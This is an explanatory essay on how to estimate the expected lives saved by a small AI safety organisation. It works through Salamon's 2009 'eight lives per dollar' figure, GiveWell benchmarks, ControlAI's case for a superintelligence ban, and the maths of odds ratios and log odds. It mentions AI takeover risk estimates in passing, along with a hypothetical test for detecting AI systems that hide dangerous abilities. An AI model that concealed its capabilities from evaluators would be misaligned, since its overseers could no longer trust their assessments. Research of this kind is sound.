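# Estimating the expected lives saved by a small AI safety organisation

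## What an estimate of lives saved claims, and where the practice came from

An estimate of expected lives saved is a number that someone attaches to a project that might prevent a disaster. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm, the disaster is usually a catastrophe in a strict sense: an event that kills everyone alive, or nearly everyone. Some founders, donors and job-seekers in the field believe that even a small organisation could make such an event slightly less likely. The calculation turns that belief into a figure they can set beside the cost. At its core is one multiplication:

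expected lives saved = (probability of catastrophe without the project − probability of catastrophe with it) × number of lives at stake

If a project lowers the probability that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9.99%, the reduction is one in ten thousand. Multiplying that by the 8 billion people alive gives 800,000 expected lives saved. People argue about where the two probabilities come from and how much of the difference a project can fairly claim credit for.

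A smaller case shows what goes into each term. A village council is deciding whether to hire a lifeguard for its bathing lake. Nobody has drowned there in living memory, so the council has no drowning rate to look up. One councillor, who knows how cold the water is and how far out the teenagers swim, puts the chance of a drowning this summer at 5% without a lifeguard and 2% with one. These are personal probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 (or percentages) that express how strongly someone believes something. Multiplying the difference of 3 percentage points by one life gives an expected value of 0.03 lives saved. In most summers the lifeguard will make no difference, but 0.03 is the average over many such summers if the councillor's probabilities are right. If the lifeguard's wage is $6,000, this costs $200,000 per expected life saved.

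The counterfactual effect of a project is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and only that difference belongs in the formula. Suppose a lifeguard pulls five swimmers out of a lake over a summer. Counting all five rescues would overstate the lifeguard's effect, because friends would have reached some of the swimmers, others would have struggled back alone, and the sailing club might have paid for a lifeguard if the council had refused. For an AI safety organisation, the probability without the project is the baseline risk, which has to allow for everything that other researchers, companies and governments would do anyway.

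### A talk in 2009

The best-known early estimate of this kind came in a talk at the end of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Anna Salamon gave the talk for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event live, gave the title as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". Much of the talk was about decisions in general, with the risk from AI as the worked example. Salamon argued that people act from habit and roles more than from goals. For example, they spend four years in medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without having compared salaries. She thought they would do better to write down estimates, however rough, and use them.

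A viewer listed her inputs afterwards in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post that borrowed them for a calculation of its own. There were four:

| Input | Salamon's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds the AI, before humanity dies of something else | 80% | 80% |
| The AI kills us, if it has no safeguards | 80% | 64% |
| Humanity manages to build safeguards | 40% | 26% |
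| Current work is what saves us | 30% | about 7.7% |

The post gives the product as 7%, which is the chance that the danger is real and present-day work averts it. The reporter for The New Atlantis mistook this for the chance of the world ending. On these inputs, the chance that someone builds the AI and that it would kill everyone without safeguards is 64%. The 7% is already the difference in the chance of extinction with and without the work, so it can go straight into the formula. Seven percent of 7 billion people is 490 million expected lives.

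Salamon then restated the total as rates for the time and money a listener could give. "You can divide it up, per half day of time, something like 800 lives," she told the audience, and she gave a similar figure for $100 of funding. The two rates agree if half a day of work costs $100, or roughly $50,000 for a working year. At 8 lives per dollar, the total of 490 million lives implies that she had in mind an effort of about $61 million.

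That sum helps identify what was being estimated. The forum post took "current work" to mean the Singularity Institute's own. But $61 million would have been more than a century of the institute's budget at the time, and its summer fundraising drive two years later aimed for $250,000. The arithmetic fits better with a field-wide effort, of which the institute was one part. In that case, 8 lives per dollar is an average over the whole field, not an estimate of what the next $100 given to one group in it would do.

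The same post also shows how much the result depended on the assumptions. Its writer kept all four of Salamon's numbers but thought there was only a 20% chance that AI would be the conceptually clean kind of system the institute was preparing for. That extra assumption cut the estimate from 7% to 1.4%. The writer gave a 60% chance to a messier kind of AI, and worried that in that case funding the institute might do slight harm by drawing attention away from the messier kind. Some readers replied that figures such as "80% that AI will kill us" had no content. One reader had already built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as the defaults, so that people could enter their own.

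Salamon had warned, "Don't trust this calculation too much," because it rested on many simplifications and estimated figures, and she advised recalculating more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said that she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and that the bargain seemed robust. In her view, a gradual arrival of advanced AI might make the result ten times smaller, but that would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time. These remarks are in some tension, and a listener could reasonably have come away either wary of the estimate or reassured by it.

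Published reactions to the talk at the time were split, though not over its arithmetic. The New Atlantis said that estimates like this were always a little absurd and that this one seemed especially silly. The Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* was friendly and called the conclusion, that people should put far more effort into AI, "absolutely correct". Its one quibble was that Salamon had counted only human lives. Future AI systems might be as intelligent and sentient as people, and if so, their welfare should count too.

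### Eight lives per dollar

People soon restated the figure as "8 lives per dollar", and by the summer of 2011 the institute's online followers were using it. Several donors had promised to match gifts up to $125,000 until the end of August, and the figure came up as a reason to give in the discussion under the announcement.

One reader called 8 lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and said that if the claim was true, the money would go to the institute. Another concluded that a back-of-the-envelope calculation that produces such a number is probably wrong. This second reaction rests on an argument about how much evidence an extreme claim needs, which a later section discusses.

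A third reader, who hadn't watched the talk, worked out what the number implied. Eight lives per dollar means that each dollar has about a one-in-a-billion chance of averting human extinction. Doubling the institute's budget for a year would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting it, which implies a budget of around $500,000. The reader wrote that the claim did not sound obviously crazy when put that way, but that it was more than one should grant an organisation merely for saying that it worked on extinction.

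This was the most useful comment in the thread. The figure of 8 lives is shocking because one of its two factors is the population of the Earth. Dividing that out leaves a claim about a small charity and a probability of 1 in 2,000, which people can at least argue about with some sense of scale. But the 1 in 2,000 is no better supported than the original figure, because it rests on the same four inputs from the talk, and none of them was evidence about what the institute had achieved or was likely to achieve.

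As people repeated the number, they lost track of its details. In another discussion, someone remembered an estimate of eight lives per dollar, "no doubt impressively caveated", but didn't have the caveats to hand. Someone else could not recall whether it had referred to gifts to the institute or to work on extinction risks in general. In September 2013 a critic posted a list of quotations that included, under Salamon's name, "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". This version carried no warning and named a recipient, although Salamon's sentence had mentioned $100 of funding without saying who would receive it.

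The argument that followed was bad-tempered, and neither side was entirely right. Defenders of the institute said that the critic had taken the number out of context. Others checked the recording and pointed out that a slide showed the same claim while Salamon spoke, so it was not an offhand remark. One objector cared less about the size of the figure than about the method, which seemed to them like multiplying made-up numbers to get a self-serving result. Salamon eventually replied herself, writing that the issue seemed more complicated than it had in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation could do was lower, "though still high", and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

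She withdrew the claim of robustness about four years after making it, in a comment thread that few of the people who had repeated the number would see. Anyone who publishes such an estimate now can likewise expect readers to remember the ratio but not the paragraph around it.

### Who makes the estimate now, and for what

Salamon's two units, half a day and $100, still match the two most common uses of these estimates. Donors want to know the lives saved per dollar so they can choose between grants. Job-seekers want to know the lives saved per year of work, and have to subtract those the next-best applicant would have saved in the same job. Founders have a harder problem, because they are asking whether an organisation that doesn't exist yet would justify its whole budget and its use of staff who might otherwise do good work elsewhere.

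Economists make a related calculation for governments. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the value American policymakers put on an existing life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head, or $5,000 a year over two decades. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, reducing the chance that all 330 million Americans die by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion.

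This is the formula with a price on each life. It gives the value to a government of a reduction in risk, but does not show whether a ten-person organisation could achieve that reduction. A private donor also needs a different benchmark. The $10 million is what a rich country will pay to save one of its own citizens, and a donor who can save a life elsewhere for far less needs a better reason to fund a project than that it saves lives for less than $10 million each.

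The usual benchmark for donors is GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Most of the charities it picks work in poor countries, and it relies mostly on evidence from field trials. In 2026, people citing its figures put the cost of saving a life through its top charities at about $3,000 to $5,500. At $200,000 per expected life, the village lifeguard is cheap by the standards of American policy but expensive by GiveWell's.

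Even this benchmark is an estimate, and it has had to be revised upward. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer was telling people that $200 could save a life. That year GiveWell thought it reasonable to expect that VillageReach, a health charity, would save lives for under $1,000 each, and it defended the figure by saying that the calculation made many conservative assumptions. About two years later, it estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could save a life for up to $1,600. GiveWell expected that figure to rise, and it did. The early figures were several times too low even though these charities deliver known treatments to people who can be counted. There is no similar record for correcting an estimate about an event that has never happened.

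People have compared the two kinds of estimate from the start. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) opens by saying that GiveWell's followers had asked several times for its view of the Singularity Institute and of the value of a donation to it. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky revisited the dispute in a published email conversation (Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, 2014). Karnofsky recalled that he had found many, though not all, of the institute's supporters "pretty unreasonable" in how they compared it with the Against Malaria Foundation.

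### An invented organisation

The rest of the calculation uses a hypothetical new AI safety organisation with ten staff. It spends $2 million a year for five years, or $10 million in all. Its founder believes its work will multiply humanity's odds of survival (the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe) by 1.001.

At Salamon's 2009 rate, $10 million would save 80 million lives. Through GiveWell's top charities, the same money would save between about 1,800 and 3,300. To match that with 8 billion lives at stake, the organisation would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by between 0.2 and 0.4 in a million. It would easily achieve this if the founder's belief is anywhere near right, and the figure of 1.001 sounds modest. It is much less clear what the founder claims will survive, and until when.

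## Stating exactly what the organisation might achieve

The founder also doesn't say what the ten staff would achieve, so nobody could check the claim as it stands. Real organisations usually start with a more definite goal, then argue that achieving it would make catastrophe less likely. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, did this in 2026 when it asked donors for a much larger budget. It wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that the group would have about a 10% chance of winning such a ban with $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million.

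### What ControlAI offered donors

ControlAI's plan is based on the view that governments have not acted because hardly anyone has told politicians plainly that leading figures in AI fear human extinction. Its staff brief lawmakers one by one and end each meeting by asking them to sign a public statement. The group also buys advertising and urges people to write to their representatives. Miotti and colleagues argue that junior staff can repeat this work in country after country, and that more money would therefore produce more of the same results.

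With fewer than 15 people in 2025, ControlAI signed up more than 110 British lawmakers, and about half of those it briefed gave their support. In Canada, a single employee with no background in policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings followed. In the United States, the group met 18 members of Congress in five months, with one employee for most of that time. More than 30,000 people used its online tools to send lawmakers about 200,000 messages.

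In the statement they signed, the British lawmakers warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and called for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they did not ask for a ban. A lawmaker could sign that and still vote against prohibition. The 110 signatures are therefore good evidence that ControlAI can get politicians to take the subject seriously, but much weaker evidence that it can get a ban.

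Later campaigns went further and asked for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's 2026 statement for Canada, signed by politicians from several parties, calls for an international regime to prohibit it. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a bill banning superintelligence, in a letter that ControlAI published. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This exchange is more useful to a donor than the earlier count of signatures because it concerns the ban itself and includes the government's refusal.

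The $50 million a year that ControlAI was asking for is not much by the standards of American politics. Miotti and colleagues put spending on the fight over abortion at roughly $400 million in 2024, and on marijuana at $185 million. They expect to need less because those contests set one large group of voters against another, while almost nobody wants to die. But AI companies stand to lose from a ban whatever their staff think about extinction, and a reader asked whether the estimate allowed for that. Miotti replied that it did, and that the companies were already increasing their lobbying regardless of ControlAI's funding. He cited the nearly $130 million that Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund raising more than $125 million to spend against candidates who favour regulation. Each sum is more than twice ControlAI's proposed yearly budget.

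As for the 10% and the 30%, Miotti and colleagues explained in a footnote that they had produced them "mostly by gut feeling". They also called the $50 million a very rough figure that could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. They did list six barriers that they had considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as how many advert views a dollar buys, turn out to be right.
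3. The approach works at around $50 million a year, and donors keep giving at that level if an agreement takes more than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively, and public debate does not get distracted or confused.
6. The United States, China and other major powers agree to a ban and try to enforce it, or else a smaller coalition is strong enough to deter everyone who stays out.

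If these barriers came one after another and were equally hard, a 10% chance of clearing all six would mean about a 68% chance of clearing each, since 0.68⁶ is about 0.1. The 30% figure would require about 82% for each.

The six barriers are unlikely to be equally hard to overcome. ControlAI's advertising plans give some idea of what it would take to make superintelligence a top-ten issue. Miotti and colleagues expect a $50 million budget to buy around 2 billion advert views in the United States, which is seven or eight per adult. They also estimate that the average person has to see each of the group's key messages at least seven to ten times to remember it. On those figures, the money would be just enough for the average American to remember one message, or for a smaller group to remember several. Making superintelligence a top-ten issue would also take press coverage and lawmakers' speeches,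 and even then rival powers would still be far from agreeing a treaty. Someone who gave the top-ten issue and the treaty a 25% chance each would put the chance of achieving both at about 6%, before considering the other four barriers.

### The argument over the headline

ControlAI also posted its case on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety discuss it, under the title "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". One reader called the title clickbait and voted strongly against the post, because the only support for the headline was the footnote about gut feeling. The reader thought the content was reasonable and offered to change the vote if the title were changed to describe it. Critics asked why the larger budget should give a 30% chance of success rather than 3% or 0.3%.

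Someone replied that people on the forum routinely use gut-level probabilities to show how confident they are. The critics still objected that this habit might be a bad one, and that anyone who sees a title giving the probability of an event will expect an explanation of that particular probability.

The critics had the stronger argument. Between colleagues, "about 10%" is more informative than "a real chance" because it rules out both 1% and 50%. But a donor deciding whether to give $50 million needs some reason to share that belief, and an honest report that someone holds it is not a reason. Some readers fairly asked for a forecasting record, which a later section discusses.

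One of the three co-authors then explained how they reached the figures. Two of them had guessed separately, and both arrived at roughly 10% and 30%. This is weak confirmation, since colleagues who know the same facts and want the same budget tend to guess alike. The co-author first gave each barrier a probability, assuming that the campaign had cleared the previous one, but grew suspicious of the method because listing more barriers can make the product as low as one likes. The final figure was a gut feeling, though slightly lower than the one before the exercise. So the 68% per barrier is only implied by the headline figure, and nobody at ControlAI had offered it as an estimate.

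ControlAI changed the title to the present one, about preventing extinction on a $50 million budget. The reader who had objected called it much better and changed their vote. Another reader found it slightly more sensational than the old one, and this criticism is fair for the purpose of estimating lives saved, because the new title drops the probability that the old one gave for a ban and replaces the ban with a larger claim, the prevention of extinction.

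Another reader asked whether 10% meant the chance of success after one year of funding at $50 million or after several years at that level.

### What a claim has to name

Before a donor can do anything with the 10%, five more things have to be settled:

- the outcome, in words that would let two people agree on whether it had happened
- the deadline
- the total spending up to that deadline
- the chance of the same outcome, by the same date, without the organisation
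- how much the outcome would lower the risk of catastrophe

"A ban on superintelligence" could mean different things in law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in two ways. One definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Depending on how broad the range has to be, that could include systems that companies already sell. The other covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, and a company could dispute for years whether its system met that description. What a treaty would forbid depends on which definition it used. ControlAI's own list of barriers also leaves open whether China would join, because a ban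 without China would count as success if the countries behind it were strong enough to deter China.

Forecasts seem to change with the wording too. In 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) before 2030. On a looser question in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, forecasters gave a 16% chance that the two countries would be party to any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development by 2030. Only 22 people had answered the looser question, so the exact gap means little, but a treaty that only monitors AI is easier to get than one that limits it.

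The deadline and the total spending have to be settled together. ControlAI hoped for a ban "in the next few years", and one of its six barriers was that donors might stop giving if an agreement took longer than a year. The 10% is therefore probably the chance of success after several years of funding. At $50 million a year, three years would cost $150 million and five years would cost $250 million. With the stated range of $30 million to $80 million a year, the same 10% could cost anything from $30 million, for one year at the low end, to $400 million, for five years at the high end. The budget also leaves out the income that staff give up, since many of them, according to Miotti and colleagues, could earn considerably more elsewhere.

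A donor also has to ask what the extra money would change. ControlAI would presumably go on campaigning at its present size without the $50 million a year, so the donor needs to compare what it might achieve with each budget. Extra dollars may achieve less than earlier ones. By ControlAI's own estimates, going from $50 million to $500 million raises the probability by 20 percentage points, so each of the additional 450 million dollars adds less than a quarter as much probability as each of the first 50 million.

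The chance of a ban without the organisation is the hardest of the five to estimate, because so many other people want one. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If a ban did come, the politicians who sponsored it, the researchers who spoke up and several campaign groups could all fairly claim some of the credit.

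The 5% on Metaculus is an imperfect guide to the chance of a ban without a larger ControlAI. The forecasters were predicting the actual future, in which ControlAI is already at work and might get the money to grow. They were also predicting a treaty that limits advanced AI, which is easier to achieve than a full ban. Someone who trusts that forecast should therefore put the chance of a full ban before 2030 below 5%. To accept ControlAI's 10% for the same period, they would have to believe that $50 million a year would at least double the chance.

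### From a ban to a lower risk of extinction

ControlAI's leaders don't claim that a ban would end the danger for good, even if the campaign succeeds and governments sign. In the discussion of the post, Miotti wrote that a ban "isn't a one-and-done", because institutions would have to enforce it and update it as technology improved. Powerful AI systems below the threshold would still exist. Amadori has written that a ban would give people extra decades to work out what to do, but would not solve the problem indefinitely.

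Delaying extinction by decades would be worth a great deal. One LessWrong reader calculated that giving everyone twenty more years of life for a billion dollars would cost less than a cent per year of healthy life. The arithmetic is right, since 8 billion people living twenty years longer is 160 billion years, but the calculation assumes that the ban succeeds and that everyone would otherwise have died at the start of those twenty years. The example also shows why a claim about extinction needs its own date, separate from the deadline for the ban. A ban that holds until 2060 and then collapses prevents extinction by 2050 but may not prevent it by 2100.

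People who agree that a ban would help can disagree widely about how much. Amadori considers it "extremely overdetermined that we all die without a global ASI ban", which implies a risk close to 100% without one. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the scenario with the most political will to prevent it and 75% in the scenario with the least. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, and Greenblatt's scenarios differ in more than whether there is a ban. Even so, someone with estimates like Greenblatt's would expect political action to reduce the risk a lot but not eliminate it.

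Another complication tends to shrink the benefit. Governments are most likely to agree on a ban when the public is alarmed and AI companies are under heavy pressure to be careful, but then the risk may be lower than average even without a ban. The right comparison is between the risk with and without a ban in circumstances where one could happen, which a general estimate of the risk from AI does not provide.

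Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign like ControlAI's runs for three years, costs $150 million and raises the chance of a ban from zero to 10%. Suppose also that a ban would cut the risk of extinction by 2100 from 20% to 10%. The campaign then lowers the risk by 10% of 10 percentage points, or one point, from 20% to 19%.

If a ban had an 8% chance even without the campaign, the risk without the campaign would be 19.2% rather than 20%, because the possible ban already lowers it by 0.8 points. The risk with the campaign is still 19%, so the campaign lowers it by 0.2 points.

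| Chance of a ban without the campaign | Chance with it | Fall in extinction risk | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1 point | $150 million |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | $300 million |
| 8% | 10% | 0.2 points | $750 million |

The campaign does the same work and succeeds equally often in every row. But lowering the risk by one point costs five times as much in the last row as in the first, entirely because of a number that ControlAI's headline didn't include.

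This subtraction assumes that 10% is the total chance of a ban in a world with the campaign. ControlAI's talk of having "a shot" at winning could also mean a 10% chance that the campaign itself brings the ban about. If so, and if the 8% chance of a ban by some other route were independent of the campaign's success, the campaign would make the difference 9.2% of the time (92% of 10%) and would lower the risk by 0.92 points. But the two chances are surely connected, since a receptive government makes both the campaign and its allies more likely to succeed. The true figure on this reading therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.92 points. One sentence explaining what the 10% referred to would have narrowed that range considerably.

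The example also assumes that a campaign achieves nothing unless it wins a ban. A campaign might instead win weaker regulation that does some good, or provoke a reaction that does harm. A fuller estimate would include the probability of each of these outcomes and its effect on the risk.

The invented founder can use the same list. Suppose the ten staff are building a test that detects when an AI system is hiding dangerous abilities, and they want the leading AI companies to adopt it within five years, at a cost of $10 million. The founder puts the chance of this at 10%. If nobody else would have produced such a test, adoption has to raise humanity's odds of surviving to 2100 by about 1% for the average effect to be the claimed factor of 1.001, because a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. If there was already an 8% chance that the companies would adopt an equally good test from someone else, the organisation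 adds only 2 percentage points, and adoption has to raise the odds by about 5%, which is a far stronger claim about one test than a factor of 1.001 appears to be.

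## Turning a belief into odds and a change in probability

The founder's figure of 1.001 multiplies humanity's odds of survival, but the formula for expected lives saved uses a change in probability. Converting one to the other requires an estimate of the probability that humanity survives without the organisation, and the result depends heavily on that estimate.

### From odds to microdooms

Suppose the founder thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to 2100 if the organisation never exists. The odds of survival are the 80% divided by the remaining 20%, or 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.001 makes them 4.004 to 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one: 4.004 divided by 5.004 is 80.016%. The risk of catastrophe has fallen from 20% to 19.984%, which is 160 microdooms. (A microdoom is a change of one in a million in the probability of catastrophe.)

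The same steps work for any starting point. Write *s* for the probability of survival without the organisation and *r* for the odds factor. The old odds are s/(1 − s) and the new odds are rs/(1 − s). Dividing the new odds by themselves plus one gives

new probability of survival = rs / (1 − s + rs)

and subtracting *s* from that gives

fall in risk = s(1 − s)(r − 1) / (1 + s(r − 1)).

When *r* is very close to 1, the denominator of the last fraction is too, so the fall in risk is roughly s(1 − s)(r − 1).

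Medical researchers often make this conversion, because many studies report an odds ratio, their name for an odds factor, while patients want to know their risk. *A review of risk concepts and models*, which covers stroke prediction, gives a version of the same formula. MAGICapp's *How do we calculate absolute risks in the app?* takes a worked example from the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for people who review medical trials. If 30% of untreated patients have a bad outcome and a treatment multiplies the odds of it by 0.73, the treatment prevents 62 cases per 1,000 patients. The formula above gives the same result, with the risk falling from 30% to 23.8%.

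Multiplying the 30% itself by 0.73 would give 21.9%, or 81 cases prevented per 1,000, which overstates the benefit by nearly a third. This mistake is common enough that a guide for surgeons, *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part II*, includes a warning about it.

Here is what the founder's factor of 1.001 is worth at five different starting points:

| Chance of survival without the organisation | Odds of survival | Fall in risk | Share of the risk removed |
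|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9.9 microdooms | 0.001% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 160 microdooms | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 250 microdooms | 0.05% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 160 microdooms | 0.08% |
| 99.6% | 249 to 1 | 4.0 microdooms | 0.1% |

The factor changes the probability of survival most when that probability is 50%, where s(1 − s) is largest, and changes it little near 0% or 100%. If survival is almost certain, there is hardly any risk left to remove. If survival has only a 1% chance, raising that chance by a tenth of a percent of itself adds about 0.001 percentage points. Somebody who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.38%, and so survival at 99.62%, gets 3.8 microdooms from the same factor that gives the founder 160. The two could agree about how much the organisation's work improves the odds and still differ by a factor of about 40 in their estimates of the risk it removes.

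### Counting in bits

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people working on AI safety should measure their progress in humanity's log odds of survival. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the contributions of different projects can be added. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds. The founder's factor of 1.001 comes to about 0.0014 bits. If their effects multiplied, it would take nearly 700 organisations with that factor to double the odds.

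Yudkowsky's reasons had more to do with morale than with arithmetic. He thought survival so unlikely that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", which makes it hard to keep working towards survival. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary, says people can respond by changing their psychology, talking themselves into hope, or changing their goal. Yudkowsky chose the last. Humanity either survives or doesn't, but log odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so people can always try to raise them a little. He called the new goal dying with dignity and counted each bit as one unit of dignity.

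He published this on April 1, which left some readers unsure whether he meant it. Jeffrey Ladish, who replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, had heard him say nearly all of it at other times. Ladish was willing to accept log odds as the thing to maximise but found the name depressing. He suggested "play to your outs", a phrase from card games, where a losing player works out which draws could still win and plays for those. He thought the strategy was the same and only the mindset differed.

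One commenter on that reply couldn't see what the log odds added. Another answered that people can often tell that plan A is better than plan B even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, and that a scale on which the two plans score differently helps them choose. That may well be true, but sensing that one plan is better isn't enough to work out how many bits better it is.

Yudkowsky's shorthand, which counts doubling the chance of survival as one bit, also works only when the chance is small. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% is almost exactly one bit, but going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six, which is about 2.6 bits. Yudkowsky also treated some bits as more urgent than others. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, the middle row of the table, because effort mattered more there.

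### What an optimist and a pessimist can agree on

Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims and disliked most of the wording, but he liked the use of log odds. He argued that people with very different views of the danger would find it much easier to agree that something is worth one bit than that it halves the risk.

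Asked to explain, Christiano gave an example. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%. Then someone finds a practical way to make sense of the alien knowledge inside an AI model, a problem both consider extremely important. Christiano's estimate might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. One has halved and the other has barely moved, yet in bits they are close:

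| Risk before | Risk after | Odds of survival multiplied by | Bits | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.25 | 1.17 | 10 percentage points |
| 99% | 98% | 2.02 | 1.01 | 1 percentage point |

So the example holds up, and the two would roughly agree on how good the research was. They would still disagree by a factor of ten about how much catastrophe it averted, which is what an estimate of lives saved uses. Christiano himself distinguished how much a result helps, which bits mostly capture, from how doomed humanity is anyway. He thought the real disagreement was about the latter.

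(These factors are too large for the short formula, by the way. For the optimist, s(1 − s)(r − 1) gives a fall of 20 percentage points, twice the true figure. The shortcut is safe for 1.001 and should be left alone for anything much bigger.)

Christiano also offered a model of why bits might be the natural unit. Suppose that solving alignment takes research of at least a certain quality, a threshold that nobody knows. Nobody knows how good the research will turn out to be either, and the possibilities follow a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails. Good work moves the whole distribution upwards. If *m* is its middle, *T* the threshold and *k* a number that sets its width, then

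odds of success = e^((m − T)/k)

and the natural logarithm of the odds is (m − T)/k. Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/k to the log odds whatever the value of *T*. An optimist who thinks the threshold is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will therefore credit the same work with the same number of bits, and neither has to persuade the other about the threshold.

Another reader explained the idea with a combination lock that has ten digits on each dial and an unknown number of dials. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides 3.32 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 10), however many dials there are. If the lock has three dials, about 6.6 bits remain, and the chance of opening it with one guess rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it has ten, about 29.9 bits remain, and the chance rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion, so the guess will almost certainly fail.

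The lock analogy is slightly inexact because its bits come from the logarithm of the probability, which nearly matches the log odds only while success is unlikely. If the lock had a single dial, learning the digit would still provide 3.32 bits of information, but it would make success certain and the log odds infinite. The difference hardly matters for a pessimist like Yudkowsky, but it does matter for someone who starts at an 80% chance of survival.

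### Does the curve have this shape?

Christiano presented the logistic distribution as a conditional assumption, and nothing known about AI research requires it. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, looked for a scale on which each step down in extinction risk would be worth the same spending. Howes considered log odds, an obvious candidate, but found that statisticians use them mainly for mathematical convenience, and did not claim to have found a good argument for minimising them.

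The shape of the curve matters most to pessimists. If a small advance is worth 160 microdooms to someone who puts the chance of survival at 80%, its value to someone who thinks the threshold is so high that the chance is 1% depends on the curve. It is worth 10 microdooms on the logistic curve and about 15 on an ordinary bell curve of any width, so a donor would reach much the same conclusion with either. On a Cauchy distribution, which has very fat tails, it is worth about 0.5, or 20 times less than on the logistic. This is because a 1% chance on the Cauchy curve consists mostly of huge lucky surprises, and moving the middle a little barely affects those. Nobody has data that would rule out the Cauchy curve.

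Medical researchers face a version of this problem, but they have better evidence because they can compare a treatment's results in patients at different levels of risk. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, describe the usual assumption in medicine as a constant relative risk, meaning that a treatment removes the same share of everyone's risk, so the patients at highest risk gain the most. Another assumption is a constant odds ratio, under which the benefit follows a curve. They point out that both assumptions rested on purely empirical considerations, with no theory behind them, and propose a model in which patients at moderate risk gain more than those at low or high risk, as in the middle rows of the founder's table. They built the model from logistic and similar S-shaped curves, however, so this result depends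 a good deal on that choice.

For the founder, the choice between the two assumptions could matter more than anything else in the calculation. At 80% survival, multiplying the odds of survival by 1.001 removes 0.08% of the risk. If the organisation would remove that same share whatever the risk was, someone who puts the risk at 99% should credit it with about 790 microdooms, whereas the constant odds factor gives 10. At a risk of 0.4%, the constant share gives 3.2 microdooms and the constant odds factor gives 4.0, so either assumption will do. Someone who thinks the risk is high has to explain how the project works in order to choose between them.

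If the danger comes from a single system, and the founder's test for hidden dangerous abilities has a fixed chance of catching it, the test removes a fixed share of the risk even when the risk is very high. If there are hundreds of dangerous systems and any one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe, catching some of them reduces the risk very little. High estimates of risk often rest on something like the second case, so a pessimist who uses the 790 figure would need to explain why the second case doesn't apply.

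### When the outcome may already be settled

An 80% chance of survival can stand for quite different beliefs. The founder might think that the future hangs in the balance, with survival the likelier result. Or the founder might think that alignment is either easy or impossible, that nothing people do will change which, and that "easy" has an 80% chance. The overall odds are 4 to 1 in both cases. Suppose the organisation multiplies the odds by 1.001 within every scenario the founder can imagine:

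| What the 80% stands for | Fall in overall risk |
|---|---|
| An 80% chance of survival in every scenario | 160 microdooms |
| A 70% chance that survival is certain, a 10% chance that catastrophe is certain, and a 20% chance of a toss-up | 50 microdooms |
| An 80% chance that survival is certain and a 20% chance that catastrophe is certain | 0 |

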